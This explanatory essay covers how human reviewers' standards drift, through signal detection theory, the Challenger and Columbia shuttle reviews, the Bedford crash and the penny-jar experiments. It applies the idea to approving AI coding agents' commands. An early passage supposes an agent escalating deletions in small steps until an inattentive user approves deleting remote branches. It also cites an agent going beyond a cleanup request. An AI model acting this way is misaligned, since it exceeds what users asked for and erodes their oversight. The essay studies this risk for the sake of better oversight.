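# Normalization of deviance and gradual drift in human reviewers' standards

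## What it means for a reviewer's standard to drift

A reviewer is someone who accepts or rejects items in a series, such as an engineer who signs off launches, a teacher who marks exam scripts, or a programmer who approves the commands that an AI system is about to run. The reviewer's standard is the boundary they apply between what is acceptable and what is not. The standard drifts when it changes over a series of judgments without anyone deciding to change it. Standards also often change because someone decides to change them, as when an exam board lowers a pass mark, but this is not drift.

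The central claim about drift is that a person may approve a series of small departures even though they would have refused the same total change if they had seen it all at once. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the same process in a whole organization, which gradually redefines danger signals as acceptable. The claim is plausible, and almost any failure of oversight can look like drift in hindsight. It is harder to test, because people approve bad items late in a series for several reasons, some of which don't involve a change in their standard.

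Drift in reviewers' standards has become a practical question for people who work with AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such systems as pursuing goals using tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on its user's machine. Some of those actions can do damage, so many coding agents issue permission prompts, each of which asks a person to approve one action before the agent carries it out. The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows a typical prompt, with the command `npm test`, a short description ("Run the test suite") and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and stop further prompts for commands of that kind, hand the reviewing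 to an automated check, or refuse. Since August 2026 the automated check has been the default for individual and team subscribers, but people who keep the manual mode still answer the prompts themselves.

A long approval sequence contains many such prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the load at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle their users' files, some people turn the prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. The same study points out that prompts show commands but not their effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A reviewer who cannot see an action's effect has little basis for judging whether it exceeds a limit, but can always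 see that the command resembles the previous one.

In this setting, a departure might be the distance between what the user asked for and what the agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a codebase), after which the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. A user who reads approval prompts carefully might well stop at a jump like that. The worry about drift is that the agent could get there in small steps. It might delete a temporary file, then a build folder, then a local branch, then a remote one, with the user approving each step because it goes only slightly further than the last.

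### A fixed limit and a moving one

Suppose that every departure from the original rules can be measured on a single scale, where 0 means that an item follows the rules exactly. One reviewer has a fixed limit and accepts departures up to 10. Another has a moving reference point. They compare each item with the last one they accepted instead of with the original standard, and accept it if its departure is at most 2 larger. The first item has a departure of 1.5, and each later item's departure is 1.5 larger than the one before.

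| Proposal | Size of departure | Reviewer with the fixed limit | Most the moving reviewer would accept at that point | Moving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | accepts | 2 | accepts |
| 2nd | 3 | accepts | 3.5 | accepts |
| 6th | 9 | accepts | 9.5 | accepts |
| 7th | 10.5 | rejects | 11 | accepts |
| 12th | 18 | rejects | 18.5 | accepts |

The moving reviewer accepts the twelfth proposal, at 18, but would have rejected 18 as a first proposal, when their limit was 2. As they see it, they have relaxed nothing, because they applied the same rule, "at most 2 more than last time", to all twelve proposals. Only someone who still has the original scale can see the change.

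The moving reviewer can also be the stricter of the two. If the proposals rise by 2.5 each time, this reviewer rejects the first, keeps 0 as the reference and so rejects all the others, while the reviewer with the fixed limit accepts four of them. The moving rule limits the size of each step but not the total, so a long enough series of small steps can reach any level.

Even a weak pull back towards the original standard limits this drift. Suppose a reviewer accepts any departure up to 2 above nine-tenths of the last one they accepted. If each proposal departs from the original standard by 1.5 more than the last, they accept four proposals and reject the fifth, since 7.5 is more than 0.9 × 6 + 2 = 7.4. Evidence that recent items influence real reviewers is therefore not enough to show that they drift without limit. The original standard must also have almost no remaining influence on them.

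### Separating the standard from attention and skill

Both reviewers in that example see the size of each departure exactly. Real evidence is noisy, so a bad approval late in a series can come from a change in something other than the standard. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence that psychologists adopted in the 1950s, helps to distinguish such changes from a change in the standard. In this theory, each item gives the reviewer some impression of being faulty. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but their range overlaps with that of sound items, so the reviewer must decide how strong an impression has to be before they report a fault.

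A hit is the rejection of a faulty item, and a false alarm is the rejection of a sound one. Let H be the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects and F the share of sound items that they reject. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulae for the usual measures, of which two matter here:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person can tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a fault they need before they report one. It is 0 when the reviewer misses faults at the same rate as they reject sound items, and it rises as they demand more evidence, which means that they approve more. (Psychologists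 call a higher criterion "conservative", which can mislead: a reviewer who is conservative about reporting faults is lenient about approving things.)

Early in a series, a reviewer might judge 100 faulty and 100 sound items and reject 84 of the faulty ones and 16 of the sound ones. Later, on a similar batch, they might reject only 69 of the faulty ones. Three different changes could produce this drop.

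| | Faulty items rejected (of 100) | Sound items rejected (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Late, after a shift in criterion | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Late, after a loss of sensitivity | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Late, with 18 in every 100 items approved unread | 69 | 13 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

A reviewer whose criterion has shifted detects faults as well as before but lets more of them pass. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity confuses faulty items with sound ones, so they pass more faulty items and also reject more sound ones. The last row shows attentional lapses, in which a reviewer judges an item without examining it. This reviewer still applies the old standard with the old skill to the items they do examine. Rest might help them, but it would do little for someone whose standard has shifted.

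The share of faults caught is 69% for all of these reviewers, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same criticism of research on long watches, which has usually treated a fall in detections as a failure of attention. Counting false alarms helps, but the formulae still give a lower d′ and a higher c for the reviewer with lapses, even though neither skill nor criterion has changed. Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn of this confusion in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of experiments. They also describe a problem with data that contain very few false alarms. If a reviewer almost never rejects a sound item, F has no room to fall, so a shift in criterion lowers H alone and appears in the results as lost sensitivity.

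Of the three changes, only a shift in criterion looks like drift. But the shift alone doesn't establish drift, because either a moving reference point or a sensible response to new information would produce it.

### When the early standard was too strict

A reviewer may become more lenient because they have learned something. Klein and Feltmate discuss evidence of this from laboratory watches, where observers tend to overestimate at first how common the targets are and report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies found that this adjustment accounts for much of the rise in the criterion. The observers missed more targets as the watch went on, but correcting their initial overestimate was not a mistake.

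Users of coding agents may be in the same position. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they step back after an agent has performed reliably. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." That could be a fair inference from experience or the beginning of a habit, and the interviewee may not know which. Salerno and colleagues caution that designers should not take repeated approval as proof of growing trust, because it can also reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure.

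Reviewers can seem to have relaxed their standards when they have only changed how they oversee. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If that is right, someone who looked only at approvals would wrongly conclude that standards had collapsed.

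A change in a reviewer's standard is justified learning rather than drift if the evidence supports the new standard, but a record without accidents is often weaker evidence than it seems. If nearly 6% of approvals led to harm, a run of fifty would still be harmless about one time in twenty, so fifty harmless approvals in a row don't rule out that rate. The record also bears only on actions like those in it, so fifty harmless test runs are very little evidence about the first deletion. A reviewer who has learned something can usually say what it was and where the new limit lies, whereas the moving reviewer at 18 can say only that the proposal is much like the last one.

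### The gradual-versus-abrupt test

Researchers can look for drift directly by giving two groups the same final item, one after small steps towards it and the other after a sudden jump. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, illustrate this with an auditor. In one version, the auditor approves three years of impeccable accounts, and the client breaks the law in certain areas in the fourth. In the other, the client stretches the rules a little in the second year and further in the third, then breaks the law in the same way in the fourth. Gino and Bazerman predicted that the auditor would be less likely to refuse the fourth-year accounts in the gradual version, partly because people use past actions as benchmarks for new ones.

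Their four experiments appeared to support the prediction. But Bazerman wrote in a February 2025 statement on the website Many Co-Authors that a direct replication of one of the studies had failed to confirm the original finding, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. The design is still sound. A reviewer with a fixed limit would give the same verdict on the final item in both groups. If both series are the same length, reviewers in both should also be about equally tired. So if reviewers accept the final item more often after small steps, the way the series led up to it affected their judgment.

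A difference between the gradual and abrupt groups may have causes other than gradual drift. The gradual group has seen intermediate departures, and if it also saw that they turned out to be harmless, it has evidence that the abrupt group lacks. The experimenter therefore has to withhold outcomes or make them equal for both groups. A sudden jump may also regain the attention of a reviewer who had stopped reading, so that the groups differ in attention. And the jump may make the abrupt group unusually harsh. The moving reviewer in the worked example accepts a departure of 9 after five small steps but wrongly rejects it after a run of zeros, since 9 is within the original limit of 10. A third group that judges only the final item would show which of the other two had moved.

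Small steps may not always make a bad act easier to accept. PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017) describes four studies in which people were more likely to pay a bribe when the chance arose suddenly than when they worked up to it gradually. The participants were deciding how to act themselves, though, and reviewers judging other people's work may behave differently.

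### Why a high approval rate cannot show drift

A reviewer's approval rate depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that are faulty, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that the reviewer has stopped reviewing, though people often cite it as a sign of that. With prevalence p, the approval rate is 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F], where H is the share of faulty items the reviewer rejects and F is the share of sound items the reviewer rejects. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If 3% of those prompts are faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and so would someone who rejected 3% at random without reading any.

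A rise in the approval rate over time is not much more informative, since the agent may have improved or the user may have turned to safer tasks. A reviewer's standard can also drift while the rate barely changes. If one prompt in a hundred is faulty and the reviewer's hit rate falls from 84% to 34%, the approval rate rises by half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss in ordinary weekly variation. Detecting drift requires knowing which items were faulty by the original standard, and when faults are rare, that usually means planting some.

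## The Challenger flight reviews, 1977 to 1986

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the reviews that NASA held before each space shuttle launch. These reviews are a good test of the idea because the shuttle's design set an explicit original standard and engineers measured departures from it after almost every flight. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the accident to failed seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket in *The Cause of the Accident* (1986). Similar seals had been coming back damaged since 1981, and NASA had kept clearing the shuttle to fly.

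### The joint and its original standard

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster's steel case in segments. At each field joint, where two segments met, a steel tongue on one slid into a groove on the other, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap. Putty filled the space between the rings and the burning fuel. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to drive the putty outwards and compress the air ahead of it, pressing the primary ring into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup. Another pair of rings sealed the joint between the case and the nozzle. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original limit on erosion, the burning away of ring material, was therefore zero.

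Some engineers objected to the joint before the shuttle had flown. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel at the joint bent open by up to 0.052 inches at the primary ring, though the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol considered this harmless. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In a 1979 memo drafted for a superior to sign, Ray called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to the memo.

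NASA certified the joint in 1980 as having a working backup. By the end of 1982, further tests had convinced managers at Marshall that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Program rules required such systems to survive one failure, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983. Several of the managers responsible still believed the secondary ring would work in nearly all cases.

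### What the reviews accepted

A Flight Readiness Review was a chain of meetings that began with the contractor and the booster managers at Marshall and ended at NASA headquarters. The Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* lists the damage after each flight and what the reviewers heard about it. Of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, 12 had erosion in a field or nozzle joint.

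| Flight | Launched | Deepest erosion, field joints (thousandths of an inch) | Deepest erosion, nozzle joints | Did gas get past a primary ring? | How later reviews treated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 53 | 0 | no | not discussed before the next flight |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 40 | 39 | no | "acceptable" |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | 0 | 34 | no | not mentioned at headquarters |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 28 | 46 | yes | "allowable" |
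| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 38 | 0 | yes | "acceptable risk" |
| 51-D | Apr 1985 | 0 | 68 | no | never mentioned |
| 51-B | Apr 1985 | 0 | 171 | yes | "closed" |
| 51-G | Jun 1985 | 0 | 23 | yes | never mentioned |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | 0 | 64 | no | "within experience base" |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | 0 | 75 | yes | "within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B | Nov 1985 | 0 | 39 | yes | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
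| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 4 | 11 | yes | "No 61-C flight anomalies" |

Nobody raised the STS-2 erosion at the next flight's reviews, so nobody justified it. The standard first changed explicitly after 41-B. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. On March 8, 1984, reviewers at Marshall described erosion as "acceptable" for the first time, and headquarters approved the next flight later that month on the same grounds. The limit had moved from zero to 0.090 inches. Headquarters also asked Marshall for a formal review of the seals but let flights continue in the meantime. The answer arrived in August 1985.

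The erosion on 41-C was shallower than on 41-B, and the Marshall managers did not report it to headquarters. On 41-D, soot behind a primary ring showed that gas had leaked past the ring before it sealed, a problem engineers call blow-by. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, said at the next reviews that the erosion was "allowable". The two flights after 41-D had no erosion.

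51-C flew in January 1985 after a spell of record cold, with its O-rings at 53°F. Gas got past the primary ring (blow-by) in four joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. In its analysis for the next review, Thiokol acknowledged that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It called the condition "not desirable but [...] acceptable". The Rogers Commission found that by the time this 18-page analysis reached headquarters, it had been cut to a single chart that left out temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", which meant that gas could now pass the primary ring as long as the secondary ring held. It cited the review for 41-C, but that review had approved erosion, not blow-by, and NASA had officially stopped counting on redundancy two years before.

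Thiokol found the damage on 51-B when it took the nozzle apart in June 1985. One primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inches. Engineers blamed the prelaunch leak test, because at 100 psi the putty could hold the pressure and hide a badly seated ring. They raised the test pressure to 200 psi. On July 2, Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as "closed" and made the first argument for accepting erosion of a secondary ring.

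Both NASA and Thiokol understood that the stronger test blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle joints had shown erosion or blow-by on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100, and 88% at 200. Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal requirement to resolve the problem or justify flying with it, and then waived it for six flights in a row.

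By the end of 1985, O-ring erosion no longer counted as an anomaly. In December, NASA headquarters heard that flight 61-B had had no anomalies, although gas had eroded O-rings in both of its nozzle joints.

### Where the record doesn't fit a slow climb

The erosion depths in the table do not climb steadily, so they don't fit the moving reviewer's series of small steps. In the field joints, the type whose failure destroyed Challenger, the first erosion found was also the deepest before the last flight. In the nozzle joints, the depth rose and fell before jumping to 0.171 inches. The kind of damage that reviewers would accept did become more serious fairly steadily, from erosion of the first ring, to gas getting past it, to erosion of the second.

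The final launch was also a large step beyond earlier flights. On the evening of January 27, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The joint was at about 31°F the next morning. A Thiokol manager named McDonald described the conditions as "far from our experience base" in testimony printed in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. A reviewer who compared this launch's temperature with those of the launches already accepted would have refused it.

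Drift therefore explains why NASA was still flying a joint that burned, but other failures explain more about the decision to launch that morning. The night before the launch, managers plotted temperature only for flights with damage and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. According to the Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the officials who gave the final approval did not know about the recommendation against launching below 53°F or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

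### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a cycle of five steps. Engineers find a signal of danger, officials acknowledge that the risk may have risen, the engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle launches. If it comes back safely, the accepted damage becomes part of the evidence for the next review. In 1985, for example, Thiokol found the burned secondary ring on June 25, Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, the engineers traced the fault to the leak test, headquarters heard that the problem was closed, and the next shuttle flew on July 29.

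The engineers accepted the damage on three grounds. Graves, a later chief engineer of the shuttle's solid rocket motors, lists them as part of the flight rationale in the slides *Creating a World Class Safety Culture* (2020) and credits Vaughan with noticing the pattern.

Engineers could accept damage if it resembled damage on earlier flights, which formed their "experience base." As Graves puts it, each time performance got worse, the new result became the basis for judging what was normal.

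Mulloy told the Commission that the safety margin for O-ring erosion was a factor of about two and a half, because a ring with 0.125 inches missing had sealed in a test and the worst field-joint erosion was 0.053 inches. But reviewers in 1984 had compared a tested depth of 0.095 inches with a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches, a margin of about 5%. That margin was much smaller than the errors in the erosion model behind such predictions. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, examined the model and wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that some of the measurements behind it were twice the value on the fitted curve and others were half.

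The engineers believed that the erosion was self-limiting because the jet of gas would stop once it had filled the small space between the putty and the ring. That holds only if the ring seals. On 51-B it did not, so gas kept flowing past it and eroded it well beyond the predicted maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why this had not also cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints. Mulloy answered that the leak test on those joints already used the higher pressure, which would have exposed a ring that could not seal.

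Accounts differ on when these arguments appeared. Graves places them after STS-2, whereas the Rogers Commission found the first mention of the 0.090-inch maximum in a March 1984 review. If the Commission is right, the shuttle flew for more than two years after the first erosion before any review considered a reason to think the erosion was safe.

In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings had so little effect at the time. They were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with damage and suggested that a fix had worked. Some were weak, such as the damage on 51-C, which engineers attributed to cold they did not expect to see again. Others became routine because they recurred so often.

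Vaughan also names two wider causes, production pressure and structural secrecy. NASA depended on Congress for its budget each year and had to keep to a launch schedule, so it would halt flights for a clear threat but not for a long investigation of an ambiguous one. Graves counts 13 launches and two ground firings in 15 months, compared with a more usual four to six launches a year. Structural secrecy means that the organization's structure obscured how serious the problem was, though no one set out to conceal it. Senior reviewers relied on the booster project's analysis, and the internal safety office got its money and authority from the agency it was checking.

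### Did the reviewers know they were gambling?

Feynman compared the reviews to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. From experience with other solid rockets, he estimated that about one booster in a hundred would fail even with special care. At that rate, the shuttle, which has two boosters, would still have about a 62% chance of 24 successful launches in a row. The run of 24 successes therefore did very little to support NASA management's estimate of one failure in 100,000 flights.

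In its *Report Volume I* (2003) on the loss of the shuttle Columbia that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. It said the comparison is possible only in hindsight, since someone playing Russian roulette knows that they may be about to die. This is a fair objection to a claim about what the reviewers were thinking, but Feynman's point about the evidence still holds, because past flights were weak grounds for confidence whether or not anyone realized it.

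In July 1985, after the discovery on 51-B, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice president that the same failure in a field joint could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order". R. V. Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began an October report with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors. When the Rogers Commission asked whether Ebeling had raised this, the answer was "Unfortunately, not to the right people." At least by then, these engineers did not share the organization's standards. Boisjoly's memo still supports Vaughan about the earlier years, because it describes flying "without fear of failure" as the accepted position until 51-B.

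Vaughan's claim that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and its history is harder to defend. John Young, the chief astronaut, referred to "the secret seal", and James Beggs, a former NASA administrator, told the Commission he had had no specific concerns about the joint. Both were speaking after the accident, when it was more comfortable not to have known. But a single chart had replaced Thiokol's analysis of 51-C, so it is easy to believe that senior people had missed how serious the problem was.

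Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected to find misconduct in the archives but found a decision process that NASA had consistently followed. But the Rogers Commission reported some breaches of NASA's rules. Marshall was required to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer formally asked to close the erosion problem while the company was still looking for a solution, and explained to the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system then listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. As a result, the constraint did not come up at the last review.

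Some people did break rules, but the decisions that changed the standard, after flights 41-B, 51-C and 51-B, all went through the proper meetings, so stricter enforcement of procedure would not have stopped them.

### What one disaster can prove

Vaughan studied Challenger because it ended in disaster. A case chosen this way can show that a standard moved and how people justified each change. To learn how often such changes end badly, or whether organizations that drift have more accidents than those that don't, researchers would need to compare the Challenger decisions with similar ones that led to no accident.

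Feynman examined the shuttle's main engines to see whether the boosters were unusual. The original rule seems to have been that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the earliest crack had appeared. They also argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure. This looks much like the history of the O-rings, yet all three engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so a standard can move a long way without causing an accident.

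NASA did suspend flights, sometimes for months, to fix other faults. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board mentions wiring malfunctions and cracked metal balls in a supporting strut, which could clearly have led to the loss of the vehicle. NASA was under the same schedule in these cases, so production pressure alone cannot explain why it relaxed its standard for faults whose danger was uncertain but not for those whose danger was obvious.

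After Challenger, the best-known case is Columbia. The shuttle's design allowed for no debris from the fuel tank's insulating foam, but foam from the tank's left bipod ramp came off on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. At first, managers recorded each loss as an in-flight anomaly. When a large piece came off in October 2002, they gave that loss a lower status and kept flying. Two flights later, foam struck Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The board compared the engineers' experience base to an "elastic waistband" and concluded that they had normalized the foam strikes as they had the O-ring erosion.

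Columbia is weaker confirmation than it first appears, because it too was chosen because it ended in disaster, it happened in the same agency, and Vaughan worked on the board's staff. The board also found an important difference from Challenger, since it found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one the booster engineers had written.

Graves, who attended the review after the October 2002 foam loss, gives a reason to doubt that everyone's standard had moved. When the chair polled the room, Graves voted "Go" like everyone else, then told a colleague in the hall that a board member should have voted against flying. Graves also quotes an email in which the head of the mission management team called the case for flying "lousy". Someone who saw only the votes would have concluded that these people had come to accept foam loss, but at least two of them had not and were deferring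 to the specialists responsible for the tank.

### Counting omissions: the Bedford crash

Investigators can sometimes show that a lapse was habitual by counting how often it happened. On May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock engaged, a device that holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. They would have discovered this if they had moved the controls through their full range before takeoff, as the checklist required. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined recorded flight data from the crew's previous 175 takeoffs in the aircraft and reported in 2015 that the pilots had not completed the check before 98% of them.

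Those 175 takeoffs had ended safely, so the evidence of a habit doesn't depend on the accident. Other crews also neglected the check. At the board's request, the National Business Aviation Association analyzed about 144,000 business flights and found that pilots had skipped or only partly completed the check before about 18% of takeoffs. But the Bedford data contain too few complete checks to show whether the pilots let the check lapse gradually or dropped it all at once. Skipping a check is also closer to approving an item unread than to examining it and applying a looser standard.

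### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA recently faced the same accusation. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight around the Moon in 2022, chunks of charred material broke away from the Orion capsule's heat shield. According to an audit by NASA's inspector general, *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), engineers considered changing the shield's design or the capsule's path through the atmosphere. NASA kept the shield for the crewed Artemis II flight and changed the path.

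Shortly before the launch, The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* (2026) argued that NASA was accepting a departure from its standard when it needed a solution. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, objected that NASA had not first tried the new path without a crew, Scientific American reported. Danny Olivas, also a former astronaut, had served on an independent team that reviewed the problem and thought NASA had done enough work on it. He still called the heat shield "deviant" in a CNN story that AccuWeather carried.

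Artemis II flew in April 2026 and brought its four astronauts home safely. In October, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had performed as expected. Lausson (2026), in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*, writes that NASA's analysis found nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I. A safe return alone would be weak evidence that the shield was safe, for the reason Feynman gave. The drop in damage is better evidence, because NASA had changed the re-entry path to avoid the conditions it thought had caused the earlier damage.

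The Artemis managers considered the whole departure from the design at once and chose to accept it, while the shuttle reviewers never had to decide in a single review whether to go from no O-ring erosion to a burned secondary ring. Critics may still think that NASA should have replaced the Artemis heat shield before carrying a crew.

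## The penny-jar experiments on paid approvers

The shuttle reviews show how a standard shifted over one series of flights, but nobody can rerun that series with a burned secondary ring on the first flight to see whether the reviewers would have refused it. A laboratory experiment can test both gradual and abrupt changes. Gino and Bazerman did this in 2009 with photographs of jars of pennies, in the most direct such test of approvers so far. Their results were striking, but researchers can no longer rely on them.

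### The first experiment

In Study 1, 76 people, most of them students, looked at pictures of a jar on a computer screen. Three practice pictures came with the true amounts ($9.75, $10.50 and $11.25), because people tend to underestimate the money in a jar. The participants then played three phases of 16 rounds each. In the first phase, they estimated the amount themselves. In the other two, they were approvers, who accepted or rejected an estimate shown below each picture. To accept, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the true amount.

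The test took place in the second phase, where the experimenters supplied the estimates. Other participants supplied the estimates in the third phase, and approvers didn't know which estimates came from whom, so the experimenters could control the series without lying about its origin. The jars in the second phase always held about $10. For half of the approvers, the estimate began at about $10 and rose by about 40 cents a round until it reached $14 in round 11. For the other half, it stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. From round 11 to round 16, both groups saw the same estimates, which were about 40% too high. Nobody received feedback until the experiment ended.

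Over those six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the abrupt group 24%. In round 11 alone, 26% of the gradual group (ten of 38 people) approved the estimate, compared with 3% of the abrupt group (one person).

The gradual group's approvals rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimate had hardly changed ($14.02, then $14.01). A moving reference point doesn't explain this jump. At least 13 of the 38 people must have rejected about $14 and then approved it a round later. A reviewer with a moving reference point would not do that, because the reference point stays where it was after a rejection. The jump would make more sense if people compared each estimate with the last one they had seen, since round 12 was the first in which the estimate stopped climbing. Gino and Bazerman suggest that repeated violations may have made approvers less sensitive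 to them. Their tables of approvals begin at round 11, so it isn't clear how many people in the gradual group had approved the earlier increases.

### Approving the inflated figure paid

An approver earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for one they rejected. The computer had a 10% chance of checking each accepted estimate, and the approver lost $5 if a checked estimate was off by more than 10%. Gino and Bazerman chose these payoffs to resemble the position of auditors, who have a financial reason to please the clients they check.

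Let E be the estimate in dollars and p the probability, in the approver's opinion, that it is outside the 10% limit. The average return from accepting it is

0.04E − (0.10 × 5)p = 0.04E − 0.50p

For an estimate of $14, the first term is 56 cents. An approver who is certain that the estimate is inflated expects to lose 50 cents to the penalty, and so gains 6 cents on average. An approver with any doubt expects to gain more. Someone who cared only about average earnings would therefore approve every $14 estimate, whatever they thought was in the jar.

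The payoffs also became more favorable as the exaggeration grew. Knowingly accepting an inflated estimate breaks even at $12.50. In the gradual series, the estimate passed the 10% limit in round 4. Knowingly approving it lost a few cents at most until round 7 and made a profit from round 8.

An approval in Study 1 is therefore poor evidence that the approver found $14 acceptable. They may have thought it was wrong and taken a small gamble by approving it. Not everyone would take that gamble, since it meant signing a false statement, and a person who approved all six of the final estimates had a 47% chance of at least one penalty.

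The payoffs were the same in both groups, so they can't explain the gap by themselves, but they could in combination with experience. By round 11, the gradual group had already seen seven estimates outside the limit and had time to work out that approving them paid, while the abrupt group had seen none. The abrupt group's approvals then rose from 3% to 37% in six rounds, as they would if its members were working out the same thing later. Gino and Bazerman explain that rise differently, suggesting that people may have adapted to the exaggeration or begun to doubt their first judgment.

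### The three follow-up studies

| Study | People | How approvers earned money | Approved after small steps | Approved after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of accepted estimates, with a risk of a $5 penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | as in Study 1 | 43% (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 12% (rounds 11 and 12 only) |
| 3, paid by results | 73 | as in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, flat fee | 75 | $10 whatever they decided | 31% | 16% |
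| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

Study 2 tested whether approvers believed the inflated figures. After 12 rounds of approving, they estimated the jars themselves for four rounds and earned 8% of any estimate that was within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. Small steps seem to have changed what people thought a $10 jar contained, but not by enough to justify their approvals. Someone who believes a jar holds $11.14 should reject any estimate above about $12.25. The averages may also overstate the change in belief, because an estimate of $11 for a $10 jar paid more than the right answer. Gino and Bazerman acknowledge that the gradual group may instead have thought it could get away with a higher figure.

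Study 3 examined how profiting from approvals affected participants' decisions. About half of them received the original results-based payoffs, and the rest received a flat fee. Results-based pay roughly doubled the approval rate, from about 23% to 44%, so the money probably drove much of the approving in Study 1. But people on the flat fee still approved more often after small steps than after a jump (31% versus 16%). This gap was smaller than among people paid by results, though not significantly so.

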